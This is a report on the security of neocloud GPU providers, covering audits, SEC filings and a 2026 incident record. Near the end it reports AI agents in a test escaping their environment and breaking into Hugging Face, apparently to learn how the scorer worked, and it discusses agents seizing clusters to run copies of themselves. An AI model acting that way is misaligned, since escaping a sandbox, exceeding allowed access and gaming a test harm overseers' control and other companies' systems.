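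Nanos and colleagues report that Google and Microsoft pay six-figure sums to people who find the most serious security flaws, while Amazon pays less. Nvidia, AMD and Intel also have reward programmes, but Dell and Supermicro only publish advisories. Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

Standard parts can now do most of what the custom chips do, and Caliptra should narrow the gap further as manufacturers build it into ordinary processors and GPUs. A neocloud that configures BlueField properly and checks firmware before each customer starts may well be safer than its use of off-the-shelf servers suggests. If it leaves the cards in their default mode, tenants can bypass them.

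## Security staff, audits and certificates

Neoclouds need staff to check firmware, set network cards to the right mode and notice intruders. Outsiders can learn little about these people, so customers mostly rely on audits and certificates.

### What providers disclose about their staff

CoreWeave (2025) announced on February 27 that Jim Higgins had become its chief information security officer. He had held the same post at Snap and Block, a payments company. Seven weeks earlier, CoreWeave had hired a chief information officer, Sandy Venugopal, whose job also includes security. The company was more than seven years old when it made these hires, though Higgins may not have been its first security chief.

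Crusoe has a head of governance, risk and compliance, Sahar Shayestehmehr. Segal, in a profile for Contrary Research, puts Crusoe's total staff at 836 in October 2026 but doesn't explain how he got this figure. Many of those people presumably build data centres and power supplies, so the total is weak evidence about Crusoe's security.

CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda don't say on their security pages how many security staff they have. The numbers would be hard to compare with a hyperscaler's anyway, because many of Microsoft's and Google's security staff protect other products, such as Windows and Android.

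Providers are more open about round-the-clock cover, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Nebius has security staff on site at its data centres day and night, and CoreWeave promises guards at all hours in *Security & Compliance*, part of its older documentation. In *Security you can verify*, Lambda advertises "24/7/365 operations and monitoring", which could mean watching for broken GPUs as well as for intruders. CoreWeave also advertises real-time threat detection. Guards can't detect an intruder in the control plane, so a lab should ask who watches the logs at night and whether that person can disable a stolen account.

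Published work is better evidence of a capable security team than job titles are. CoreWeave publishes security advisories for its platform, and its red team found the Supermicro flaw described earlier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have published far more than CoreWeave about how they designed their security hardware.

### What each audit covers

Spheron's *SOC 2 Compliant GPU Cloud Providers* (2026) explains the difference between the two types of SOC 2 report. In a Type I report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on whether a company's controls are well designed on one particular date. For Type II, the auditor also samples records from a longer period to see whether the controls worked. If the company promises to review staff access every quarter, for example, the auditor checks whether it did. (Spheron resells GPU capacity and competes with several of the companies it describes.)

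| Standard | Who checks | Period | What can remain untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | An accounting firm | One date | Whether the controls work from day to day |
| SOC 2 Type II | An accounting firm | Usually 6 to 12 months | Products and sites outside the scope, and records outside the sample |
| ISO 27001 | A certification body | Three years, with annual checks | Whether a particular server or switch is set up correctly |
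| FedRAMP | An accredited assessor, then a federal agency | Continuing, with regular monitoring | The provider's services outside the authorised offering |
| CMMC | The contractor itself, an accredited assessor or the government, depending on the level | One to three years | Systems that don't handle defence information |

A SOC 2 report always covers the security criterion, which includes protection against unauthorised access. The audited company can add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. Lambda (2025) lists only security and availability, while Nebius' *SOC 2* adds confidentiality. Lambda's report therefore gives a lab that stores weights there less assurance about how the company handles confidential data.

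An ISO 27001 certificate covers how a company identifies security risks, chooses controls and reviews them. EY CertifyPoint (2024), which certifies Google Cloud, warns on one certificate that it checks only samples and gives no assurance about the company's performance. Another of its certificates for Google covers only the assets, services and locations listed at the back. A company lists the controls it has chosen in a separate document, the Statement of Applicability, and Crusoe provides its own under a non-disclosure agreement.

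FedRAMP is the American government's programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies. Customers need to check a service's exact status, because "Ready" isn't an authorisation. Akamai, for example, reached "High Ready" when an accredited assessor confirmed that its cloud met the baseline for highly sensitive data. Later stages cover services that an agency is still authorising and certified services.

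CMMC is the American defence department's scheme for its contractors. It affects cloud providers mainly through their customers, because a contractor that stores sensitive defence information in a cloud generally needs a provider that meets FedRAMP's moderate baseline or an equivalent.

### What the seven providers hold

| Provider | Reports and certificates | Public dates | Public scope |
|---|---|---|---|
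| CoreWeave | SOC 2 Type II; ISO 27001, 27017, 27018 | Not stated | SOC 2: bare metal and managed Kubernetes |
| Nebius | SOC 2 Type II, SOC 3; ISO 27001, 27701, 22301, 42001 | SOC 2 and ISO 27001 in place by October 2025 | SOC 2: AI Cloud, AI Studio, TractoAI |
| Lambda | SOC 2 Type II | In place by November 2025 | Security and availability; no list of sites |
| Crusoe | SOC 2 Type II; ISO 27001, 42001 | SOC 2 in July 2024, ISO in February 2026 | ISO 27001: cloud platform and managed inference |
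| Amazon | SOC 2 Type II, FedRAMP, PCI DSS and others | New SOC 2 report twice a year | GPU servers fall under the general SOC 2 report |
| Microsoft | SOC 2 Type II, FedRAMP High and others | Not stated | FedRAMP High: Azure's commercial and government clouds |
| Google | SOC 2 Type II, FedRAMP High, PCI DSS; ISO 27001, 27017, 27018 | List of services updated in May 2026 | Listed service by service |

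The neocloud entries come from the companies' own pages, including CoreWeave's *Trust Center*, a Nebius product announcement and Crusoe's (2024) announcement of its SOC 2 report. The Amazon entry and most of the Microsoft entry come from Spheron. Google Cloud publishes the most useful scope statement, a table where customers can look up each service.

Several of these standards have little to do with keeping tenants apart. ISO 27018 and 27701 cover personal data, ISO 22301 covers business continuity, ISO 42001 covers the management of AI, and PCI DSS covers payment cards. Nebius also advertises ISO 27018, 27799 and 27032, but its own table lists them as guidelines, so they aren't in the certificate column above.

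CoreWeave displays ISO badges in its trust centre, but its *Compliance Programs*, last changed in March 2026, describes the company's programmes only as "aligned" with the standards, which doesn't require an outside audit. The badges may be newer than the documentation, and a customer can request the certificates to check whether CoreWeave is certified. Spheron lists four ISO certificates for Lambda that don't appear on Lambda's security page.

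The clearest gap between neoclouds and hyperscalers is FedRAMP authorisation, which no neocloud had by mid-2026, according to Spheron's *FedRAMP GPU Cloud for AI* (2026). CoreWeave (2025) announced in October that it would pursue authorisation. *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that CoreWeave also plans to run its platform with the contractor Leidos in data centres accredited for classified work. That accreditation doesn't give the platform FedRAMP authorisation.

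### Certified providers can still have weak isolation

Lambda had a SOC 2 Type II report in November 2025. In that month's edition of ClusterMAX, Nanos, Nishball and Patel (*Lambda*) wrote that the company was still working to introduce InfiniBand security keys to separate tenants, so the SOC 2 report evidently didn't require them. The missing keys would matter less on Lambda's dedicated clusters, which the company says share no network.

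Similarly, Azure has FedRAMP High, the strictest of the ordinary FedRAMP levels, but its Nvidia driver was out of date in SemiAnalysis's tests. A customer therefore can't rely on a certificate instead of checking software versions.

Nanos and colleagues don't name the providers with the worst isolation failures, so outsiders can't look up their certificates. Some of those providers very likely had SOC 2 reports, since all nine neoclouds that Spheron compared in 2026 did.

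Auditors can miss such failures because they mainly check whether a company follows its own controls. SOC 2 doesn't require them to rent two accounts and try to access one from the other. At the provider whose monitoring token could read every tenant's records, an auditor who checked only the dashboards might have found each customer limited to its own machines.

The product a customer rents may also be outside the scope of the provider's audits and certificates. CoreWeave lists bare metal and its managed Kubernetes service as the products covered by SOC 2 Type II. The SOC 2 report may not cover CoreWeave Classic, the older platform whose shared design Patel and colleagues judged insecure, which remaining customers can use until December 9, 2026. Spheron found that the certificates of RunPod, a smaller GPU cloud, apply to its Secure Cloud but not to its Community Cloud, where customers' programs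 run on third parties' machines.

The provider pays the auditor and decides which products and optional criteria the audit includes. Nebius chose Deloitte, partly for its reputation in this kind of work, and Crusoe hired Schellman for its ISO audits, according to Shayestehmehr (2026), in *Security you can trust*. A well-known auditor risks its reputation if it approves bad controls, but it doesn't test what the client left out. CoreWeave and Lambda don't name their SOC 2 auditors on their security pages. Questions in 2026 about certificates that companies obtained through Delve, a compliance firm, are another reason to check who signed a report and what they tested.

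### A data hall that opens in month eleven

PwC's *Report of Independent Service Auditors* on IBM's cloud infrastructure covers the twelve months from May 1, 2025, to April 30, 2026. A neocloud with a Type II report for the same period could have opened a new data hall on March 1, 2026, two months before the period ended.

The report is evidence about the hall only if the system it describes includes the hall. Even then, the auditor had at most 61 days of records from there. In that time, a quarterly access review could have taken place once, and an annual recovery exercise perhaps not at all.

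The auditor may not have looked at any of those records. Suppose the neocloud has 19 older halls, and every hall produces the same number of access records each month. The new hall then accounts for 2 of the year's 230 hall-months, or 0.9% of the records. If the auditor picks 25 of the year's records at random, there is an 80% chance that none comes from the new hall. A careful auditor could deliberately sample the new hall, but a customer would have to read the test results to find out whether one did.

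The report is still some evidence about controls the company runs centrally, such as background checks, staff logins and change approval, if the new hall uses the same ones. It is much weaker evidence about locks, cabling and network partitions, which staff set up separately at each site and can easily get wrong in a hurry, as happened on the cluster without an M_Key.

If the neocloud rents its data hall, the landlord's controls may be covered by a separate report. Lambda reviews its data centre providers' SOC 2 reports, but a landlord that has just opened its first building can't yet have a Type II report with a year of evidence.

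New sites make up a large part of these companies' capacity. CoreWeave's active power doubled during 2026, so an audit of 2025 would have missed about half of it. Nebius owned only one data centre, in Finland, that operated throughout 2025, so an auditor couldn't have observed a full year at any other site it owned. Lambda's compliance team was working through the SOC 2 Type II requirements for individual sites in late 2025, which suggests that new sites don't meet them automatically.

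### Why certificates still matter

A missing certificate can be a useful warning. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* reported in 2025 that the lowest group in the first ClusterMAX rating included Massed Compute and SaladCloud, and that providers in this group lacked even SOC 2 or ISO 27001. By 2026 Massed Compute had a SOC 2 Type II report, according to Spheron, which sells Massed Compute's capacity. Massed Compute may well have improved, but customers learn less from a passed audit as more providers pass.

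Audits also make young companies do work they might otherwise put off. They have to remove former employees' accounts, keep logs and write down who will do what during a break-in, then prove to an outsider on a fixed date that they have done so. This is especially valuable at the former cryptocurrency miners. Nebius admits that independent verification "does not make things better" in itself. It describes its certificates as confirmation of controls it had spent the past year building, though the prospect of an audit probably helped to get them built.

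Large customers often won't sign without audit reports and certificates, which helps security staff argue for a bigger budget. Crusoe's job advertisement for a *Group Product Manager, Security and Compliance* lists SOC 2 Type II as required, along with ISO 27001, HIPAA (the American health privacy law) and "eventually FedRAMP". The stated purpose is to reach fast-growing groups of customers.

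## What CoreWeave and Nebius tell investors about cybersecurity

Companies listed in the United States have to describe their cybersecurity in public filings, which anyone can read without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Investors can sue them if the description is misleading. CoreWeave and Nebius trade on Nasdaq. Lambda and Crusoe are private, so they don't have to publish an annual report.

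### The SEC's rules

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted its current cybersecurity rules in July 2023. They require public companies to describe their security every year and to file a separate report after a serious incident.

American companies describe how they manage and oversee cybersecurity risks in Item 1C of their annual report, Form 10-K. They have to explain their process for managing these risks, whether they use outside assessors, how they oversee suppliers, and who is responsible on the board and in management. They must also say whether cyber threats, including past incidents, have materially affected the company or are reasonably likely to. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

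Once a company decides that an incident is material, it has four business days to report it under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for urgent news. If a neocloud found an intruder on June 1, 2026, and concluded on June 22 that the incident was material, its report would be due on June 26, almost four weeks after the discovery. The company may not delay its decision unreasonably, but checking thousands of servers could take weeks. The US Attorney General can also postpone publication to protect national security, and might do so if a foreign state had stolen a frontier model.

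The rules are looser for Nebius, which reports as a foreign private issuer, a status for companies based mainly outside the United States.

| Disclosure | CoreWeave | Nebius |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly description | Form 10-K, Item 1C | Form 20-F, Item 16K |
| Quarterly report | Form 10-Q, with updated risk factors | No Form 10-Q; results in press releases |
| Material incident | Form 8-K within four business days of the decision | Form 6-K, promptly after certain disclosures elsewhere |

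Item 16K requires the same kind of information as Item 1C. In Nebius' *Annual Report on Form 20-F*, Item 16K is separate from Item 15, which covers internal controls. Nebius (2026) filed its report for 2025 on April 30, 2026, about two months after CoreWeave filed its own.

The bigger difference is in how the two companies must report incidents. Nebius has to report a material incident on Form 6-K only if it discloses the incident to its shareholders or a foreign stock exchange, or if the law in its home country requires it to make the incident public. Investors could therefore learn of a break-in later if it happened at Nebius than if it happened at CoreWeave.

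European regulators may learn of an incident sooner. Outside its SEC filings, Nebius lists NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity directive, among its security standards. NIS2 requires cloud providers to warn national authorities within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, but the authorities don't have to publish the warning. Nebius also claims six ISO cybersecurity certifications, but its own compliance table has only four certificates, so a customer should ask which six it means. It also lists CSA STAR Level 1, which is a self-assessment.

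### How CoreWeave describes its security programme

CoreWeave's full board oversees cyber risk, without a separate committee. The chief information security officer runs the programme and briefs the board once a year, with further updates as needed, according to the text of Item 1C in Board Cybersecurity's *CoreWeave, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026). Executives review security more often than the board. One scheduled board briefing a year still seems too few for a company growing this fast. CoreWeave's *Form 10-K* (2026) shows that during 2025 it grew from 32 data centres to 43 and from about 360 megawatts of active power to more than 850.

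CoreWeave says its security team's duties include fixing vulnerabilities, attacking the company's own systems, watching for insider threats, and gathering intelligence on geopolitical and physical threats. The work on insider and geopolitical threats is encouraging for a lab worried about spies, because a company that only wanted to pass an audit probably wouldn't do it. CoreWeave also has cyber insurance, keeps outside forensic investigators on retainer, and runs regular penetration tests, in which testers try to break into its systems.

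CoreWeave checks suppliers' security before working with them and monitors them afterwards. Supplier contracts cover security controls and require suppliers to report incidents. Landlords must stay compliant with SOC 2 and ISO 27001 throughout the contract, but CoreWeave only says, here and in its compliance documentation, that its own programme "aligns" with those frameworks. This wording may just be legal caution, since CoreWeave also says that certification bodies assess its controls.

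As of March 2, 2026, CoreWeave said it had never had a cybersecurity incident that materially affected its strategy, results or financial condition. It also didn't believe any known risk was reasonably likely to do so.

### What the risk factors admit

Listed companies disclose many risk factors, partly because investors find it harder to sue over a danger the company warned them about. Most of CoreWeave's warnings about hackers, ransomware and dishonest employees would apply to any cloud provider. The more informative ones describe things that have already happened.

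In its report for the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026) warns that a breach or attack "could and have impacted our infrastructure and systems". The sentence also lists other consequences, including intruders gaining access to hosted information and stealing customers' data. It is unclear whether "have" applies to these too, which would mean that intruders have already reached customers' information. CoreWeave adds that no incident has had a material impact on its operations or financial results, which could be true in either case.

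The narrow reading seems more likely, because the words "and have" look like a late addition to a standard warning. Lawyers have good reason to add them. In October 2024 Unisys, an IT services company, paid $4 million to settle SEC charges that it had described cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew of actual intrusions. Still, a lab should ask CoreWeave which reading is right before putting model weights there.

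CoreWeave also says it has bought companies with "cybersecurity vulnerabilities or unsophisticated security measures" and expects to buy more. It doesn't say which ones. Its annual report lists Weights & Biases, OpenPipe, Marimo and Monolith AI as acquisitions. Researchers use Weights & Biases to track training experiments, so it may hold confidential records even from a lab that rents GPUs from another provider.

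CoreWeave leases or licenses most of its data centre space and tells investors that it doesn't control how the landlords run the buildings. It reviews their security but can't rule out a successful attack. It also warns that a landlord could go bankrupt or shut a site, and that government agencies could take legal action against a data centre to get into customers' accounts.

CoreWeave gives one real example of a problem caused by a landlord, the delays it announced in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that a data centre developer had fallen behind schedule and that the affected customer agreed to a later delivery. This was a construction problem, not a security failure. CoreWeave is starting to develop its own data centres, beginning with a joint venture in Kenilworth, New Jersey. That should give it more control over physical security, but the company warns that it has little experience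 of such projects and may not discover some faults until the equipment is in full use.

CoreWeave warns that its growth puts significant strain on its managers and engineers, and that its controls may not catch every error or fraud. Customers add to the pressure by setting tight delivery schedules. Most fast-growing companies publish similar warnings, but CoreWeave has also had to admit that some of its controls were inadequate.

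### The material weaknesses

A material weakness is a flaw in a company's financial controls that creates a reasonable possibility of a serious, undetected error in its accounts. CoreWeave disclosed several around its stock market listing in March 2025:

- It lacked effective IT general controls over the applications behind its financial reports. These controls govern who can use a system and who can change its software.
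- It didn't separate duties well enough. One person shouldn't be able to both create a payment and approve it, for example.
- It had too few qualified people in accounting, finance and operations.

CoreWeave attributes the weaknesses to its rapid growth and its history as a private company, when it didn't need the processes expected of a listed one. They "continued to exist as of December 31, 2025", nine months after the listing, but hadn't caused a material error in the accounts. CoreWeave has hired consultants and more staff, and is introducing controls on access and software changes. It says it is making progress but can't call the weaknesses fixed until the new controls have run long enough for it to test them.

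Management must state in each quarterly report whether the company's disclosure controls are effective. Equibles' *CRWV · CoreWeave, Inc. · Documents* (2026) lists a quarterly report filed on November 12, 2026, and a lab can find management's current conclusion in Item 4 of that report.

These weaknesses are only indirect evidence about tenant isolation, because they concern the systems that produce the financial statements. Different engineers, with different user accounts, may run the clusters. CoreWeave's clusters did well in SemiAnalysis's tests. Conversely, a company could have perfect financial statements and still leave the default partition on its InfiniBand fabric open.

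The IT weakness is still relevant to labs because a control plane needs the same limits on who can log in and change software. CoreWeave had grown too fast to set those limits properly in its financial systems, even though it was preparing to go public and knew that auditors would examine those systems. A lab should ask for evidence that CoreWeave's cluster systems had better controls in the same period.

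The weaknesses also make CoreWeave's statement about past incidents a little less reliable. Its chief executive and chief financial officer concluded that its disclosure controls, the procedures that bring information to management in time for SEC reports, weren't effective at the end of 2025. These controls cover cyber incidents as well as accounts. CoreWeave attributes the problem entirely to the weaknesses in its financial controls, so there is no sign that it missed an incident.

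### How the hyperscalers' reports compare

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, answer the same questions in Item 1C. Each year they must also publish management's assessment of their financial controls and an auditor's opinion on those controls. CoreWeave's report for 2025 contained neither, because the SEC gives newly listed companies extra time. The exemption normally ends with the second annual report, so investors should see both in early 2027. Nebius can't use this exemption because it is legally the same company as the former Yandex parent, which listed in 2011.

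In January 2024 Microsoft reported under Item 1.05 that state-linked hackers had read the email of some of its senior leaders, and in March it added that they had also reached source code. It filed the first report even though it said the incident hadn't materially affected its operations. By contrast, after Alphabet found a flaw that exposed data from its social network, Google+, it told investors that its risks were unchanged. In 2021 a federal appeals court let them sue over that statement.

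The same break-in could be material for CoreWeave and not for Amazon. Two customers provided about 65% of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, so an incident that drove one of them away would almost certainly be material. Amazon might lose a large GPU customer without much effect on its total revenue. If neither company reports an incident, that is therefore stronger evidence that CoreWeave has not had a serious break-in than that Amazon has not.

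Even at CoreWeave, whether an incident is material depends on the harm to CoreWeave's own investors. Suppose a thief copies a lab's model weights, its most valuable asset, but the lab stays with CoreWeave because it can't find GPUs elsewhere. CoreWeave's revenue wouldn't change. The company would have to consider the damage to its reputation, but it might still conclude that the incident wasn't material.

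### Which statements could prove false

| CoreWeave's statement | Type | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks may succeed despite its security measures | Standard warning | Nothing |
| Its review of landlords' security may not be enough | Standard warning | Nothing |
| No past incident has materially affected the company | Factual, with room for judgement | An earlier break-in that cost it a major customer |
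| Landlords must comply with SOC 2 and ISO 27001 | Factual | A landlord's contract without this requirement |
| The security chief briefs the board every year | Factual | A year without a briefing |
| It carries out regular penetration tests | Factual but vague | Several years without a test |

CoreWeave's statement about landlords is the most useful to a lab, because the lab can ask for the SOC 2 report and ISO certificate for the building where its servers will be. If the landlord has neither, it may be breaking its contract, so CoreWeave's statement could still be true, but the lab would know not to rely on the requirement.

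### What investors don't learn

The SEC doesn't require companies to publish how many incidents they have had, how quickly they install patches, how they isolate tenants or what their penetration tests found. CoreWeave discloses none of this in Item 1C.

Companies argue that such details would help attackers, and the SEC accepted much of this argument when it wrote the rules. The argument is convincing for network plans and unpatched flaws, but less so for the number of incidents last year or the typical time to install an urgent patch. Attackers would gain little from those figures, while labs could use them to compare providers. But a provider that published them alone might look worse than competitors that published nothing, so it has little reason to go first.

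Some of the worst isolation failures that SemiAnalysis found would probably never appear in an SEC filing. Even a listed company could reasonably have decided that the exposed monitoring data, for example, wasn't material unless customers left or sued.

A lab can learn more through its contract. CoreWeave says that some customer agreements may require it to promptly report any incident at CoreWeave or its partners that compromises certain customer data. That wording could exclude a break-in where the intruder reached the control plane but hadn't yet touched the lab's data. A lab should ask to be told about those cases too, by a deadline that starts when the break-in is discovered.

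## The record of security incidents

CoreWeave told investors in March 2026 that it had never had a material cybersecurity incident, and news outlets do not seem to have reported a confirmed break-in there since. The statement presumably covers companies CoreWeave has bought, such as Weights & Biases. But a theft of experiment records from Weights & Biases could badly hurt the affected labs without being material to CoreWeave as a whole. Nebius, Lambda and Crusoe have weaker duties to tell investors about incidents, so silence from them would be weaker evidence that no incident had occurred.

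Attackers hit many companies close to the neoclouds in the autumn of 2026. Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for AI developers that reported incidents between October and early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* later put the count at 15. Press reports name at least eleven of these platforms, and none of the eleven is CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda or Nebius. Wiz also noted social media claims of an attack on RunPod, which nobody had confirmed by early November.

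This doesn't prove that the four neoclouds escaped. One of the attacks came through a cloud provider that the press reports leave unnamed.

### What the October attackers wanted

Most of the attackers wanted access to language models. Developers often keep the keys to paid AI services in environment variables on the platform that runs their programs. In LLMjacking, a thief uses or sells these keys, and the owner gets the bill.

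Wiz followed two stolen keys, and someone tested each with a single request within 30 minutes of the theft. Days later, one key was used to make about 800,000 calls to Amazon's AI service in 30 hours, and the other about 1.7 million in 13 hours. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports bills of up to $1 million in cases that Google's Mandiant unit investigated. The thieves most often got in with a stolen cloud credential.

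Wiz found no flaw common to all the platforms and too little evidence to attribute the cases to a single group, so each case is better judged separately.

### The first break-in at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs open models for other companies so they don't have to operate GPUs themselves. It has more than 10,000 customers, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Intruders breached the company twice in October 2026, by different routes.

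Fireworks detected the first break-in on October 6. Someone had used internal credentials to read the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customers' accounts. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* (2026) traces the credentials to an employee. At first Fireworks said it had found no sign that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or personal information.

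Fireworks had to correct this in an updated bulletin, which is quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. The bulletin added account and billing information to the list and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and "incomplete models".

An incomplete model is presumably a checkpoint from a training job, so this is the kind of loss a frontier lab fears. But Fireworks mainly works with open models, so the stolen weights were probably customised versions of models that anyone can download, and worth far less than a lab's own.

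The intruder took Uber's data in this first break-in. UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers* reports that Uber notified 149,346 people that the stolen data included names, addresses, dates of birth and driver's licence numbers. Fireworks told Uber about the break-in on October 9, and Uber immediately cut its data connections.

Uber had set up alerts for unauthorised access to its environment at Fireworks, but they didn't go off because the intruder was using Fireworks' own credentials. If a provider's staff always have access, a customer's monitoring can't easily distinguish an intruder from them.

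CoreWeave's rule that customers must approve privileged access addresses this problem. CoreWeave has also announced that customers can keep the encryption keys for their stored data in their own systems. Such controls might have given Uber a chance to refuse the access, or at least to notice it. They help less once a job is running, because the program has to decrypt the data to use it.

### The break-in through a cloud provider

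The second break-in began on October 23 with a security incident at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day an intruder used access gained there to enter those machines and run an unauthorised workload, which exposed more customers' data. Fireworks says it noticed the same day and detected no further successful access to the platform its customers use. UNN reports that the intruder reached tens of thousands of files, some with customer data.

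TechRadar, UNN and Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) describe the cloud only as an outside provider and don't explain how the intruder got into it. The intruder may have crossed over from another tenant, stolen an administrator's password or got in some other way. Fireworks also has an interest in blaming a supplier, and outsiders can't compare its account with the cloud provider's.

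Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, lost chat transcripts from its AI assistant. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats* ties this loss to the break-in through the cloud. Notion learned of it slowly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 24 | Fireworks detects the intruder on its development machines |
| November 2 | Fireworks tells Notion that the intruder reached a small set of data, apparently synthetic test data |
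| November 3 | Notion disconnects from Fireworks and deletes its data there |
| November 6 | Fireworks warns that the intruder may have reached real customer data |
| November 8 | Fireworks confirms the final list, including chat transcripts |
| November 9 | Notion contacts affected customers |
| November 11 | Notion revokes keys to its own service that it found in users' messages |

The final list came 15 days after detection. During that time, any password in the transcripts still worked unless its owner happened to change it. Notion says that less than 1% of workspaces were affected and that most of the transcripts don't identify the author or the workspace.

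Notion says Fireworks had promised by contract not to retain its data. Its notice doesn't explain why the transcripts were stored there anyway. A frontier lab would want the same promise from a neocloud, but would also have to check where copies of its data end up, including on the provider's development machines.

Fireworks reported no effect on its inference services, which run models for customers and by default don't keep data. It blames a criminal group that wants to sell access to language models. No known group had claimed the theft when Whittaker reported on Uber's notices in *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers’ license information in data breach*.

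The company has since replaced credentials, removed unnecessary privileges and improved its logging. By removing those privileges, it in effect acknowledged that some accounts could do more than their work required, which makes any stolen credential more dangerous.

### How one key led to Cursor's users

Cursor, a coding tool owned by SpaceX, had given Fireworks a key to a storage area where they shared data. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026) describes what happened after Fireworks exposed the key, but does not identify which of the two break-ins exposed it.

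1. The attacker copied records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. Some contained credentials that nobody had removed.
2. Those credentials opened several of Cursor's internal tools, which held old code, support data and further credentials.
3. On October 29 the attacker used a stolen credential to put a doctored version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours.

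The tampered Claude Code extension, which at most 5,000 users received, tried to install a back door. Cursor said a key step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*.

Fireworks lost the key, but Cursor made the attack worse by sharing session records that contained live credentials. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* puts the share of customers whose credentials leaked this way at under 0.01%, but those credentials were enough to get the attacker from a storage area into Cursor's own systems. A lab can run the same risk if it leaves tokens in training logs it shares with a provider.

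### Railway, Lightning AI, Brev and Rackspace Spot

The incident closest to a failure of isolation was at Railway, which hosts applications and isn't a GPU cloud. On October 20 an intruder exploited an unknown flaw in the system that builds customers' programs and read files on the host virtual machine. One of those files held a credential that a second system wrongly accepted. The intruder then used a misconfigured link between systems to reach a credential that could decrypt customers' secrets. iTnews reports that the intruder decrypted variables from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000, and ran up an estimated $740,000 in AI charges.

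Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* names Lightning AI, a platform for building and training models, among the companies on Wiz's October list. The article gives no cause, so the case is not evidence for or against the strength of Lightning AI's isolation.

Brev, an Nvidia platform that developers use to access rented machines, had unauthorised activity from October 4 to October 20. The intruder may have obtained keys to customers' virtual machines. Nvidia replaced the keys and says it found no evidence of misuse. Nvidia hasn't explained how the intruder got in.

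Rackspace Spot was a low-cost, general-purpose cloud where customers bid for spare capacity. On November 17 an intruder with stolen login credentials created containers in customers' Kubernetes clusters and read the secrets stored there. Rackspace learned of the breach from a customer a day later. TechRadar's *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach* (2026) reports that the company then decided to close the service and gave customers until December 8 to move their data. A lab with a long training run on such a cloud would have had about two weeks to find replacement GPUs.

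### NEAR AI and the limits of confidential computing

NEAR AI sells access to models that run under confidential computing. In November 2026 an attacker found a way around that protection through a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that handled requests on NEAR AI's servers. The flaw let outsiders run their own code.

The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that the attacker took over one inference server. From there they downloaded account details for about 100 users and opened 18 agents on an older system without confidential computing. On November 8 the attacker could also have watched requests as the server processed them, including those customers sent in confidential mode.

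The hardware didn't fail. SGLang runs inside the protected area because it needs access to requests to answer them, so an attacker who controls SGLang is inside too. A lab's weights would be exposed in the same way. If the lab runs its own inference software on a neocloud, the lab is responsible for patching this kind of flaw, and its weights could be stolen even if the neocloud does everything right.

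### The July agents and Sutskever's warning

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no evidence of tampering with the models it offers to the public.

OpenAI (2026) says the test environment gave the agents no direct internet access, so they had to find their own way out of it. One of the models was an internal research prototype, which OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted.

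The agents also used an endpoint (a network address that accepts requests) belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud that runs customers' code on demand. The weakness was apparently in how the customer had set up the endpoint, not in the separation between Modal's tenants. Many neocloud customers run their own endpoints, and the provider may not know which ones are open to everyone.

In September 2026, Ilya Sutskever warned that rogue agents may next seize a neocloud to run copies of themselves. The July incident supports part of this warning, because the agents broke out of a closed test and worked together to take over another company's clusters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

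METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked, which is a different goal from surviving or copying themselves. To run copies of itself, an agent would first need its own weights. Agents normally send requests to a model and don't hold its weights. But a lab that serves its model from a neocloud has already put the weights there, next to GPUs that can run them. An agent that took over that cluster's control plane might not have to move the weights to run copies.

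It would then need GPUs it could use without anyone noticing. Paying customers would soon notice if theirs slowed down or vanished, but servers in repair or awaiting their first customer would be easier to use undetected. The intruder at Fireworks ran an unauthorised workload on somebody else's machines on October 24, and Fireworks says it noticed that day. Fireworks blames human criminals for that attack. Railway believes its intruder used AI models with their safety restrictions removed, though it hasn't published the evidence.

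It is therefore plausible that agents could soon do what Sutskever warned about, but it is still conjecture that they would choose to do it and could keep it up for long. A neocloud would need much the same defences against such agents as against criminals, but it would have less time to react.

### What failed in each case

| Case in 2026 | How the intruder got in or went further | What failed |
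|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Credentials from a worker machine | Stolen credentials, and a cluster that allowed privileged containers |
| Modal, July | A customer's endpoint | Apparently the customer's set-up |
| Fireworks AI, early October | An employee's credentials | Stolen credentials |
| Fireworks AI, October 23–24 | The cloud that hosted its development machines | The cloud's security, in a way not made public |
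| Cursor, October | A key that Fireworks held | Stolen credentials, and the customer's own unredacted records |
| Brev and Lightning AI, October | Not made public | Unknown |
| Railway, October | A flaw in the build system | Provider's isolation and configuration |
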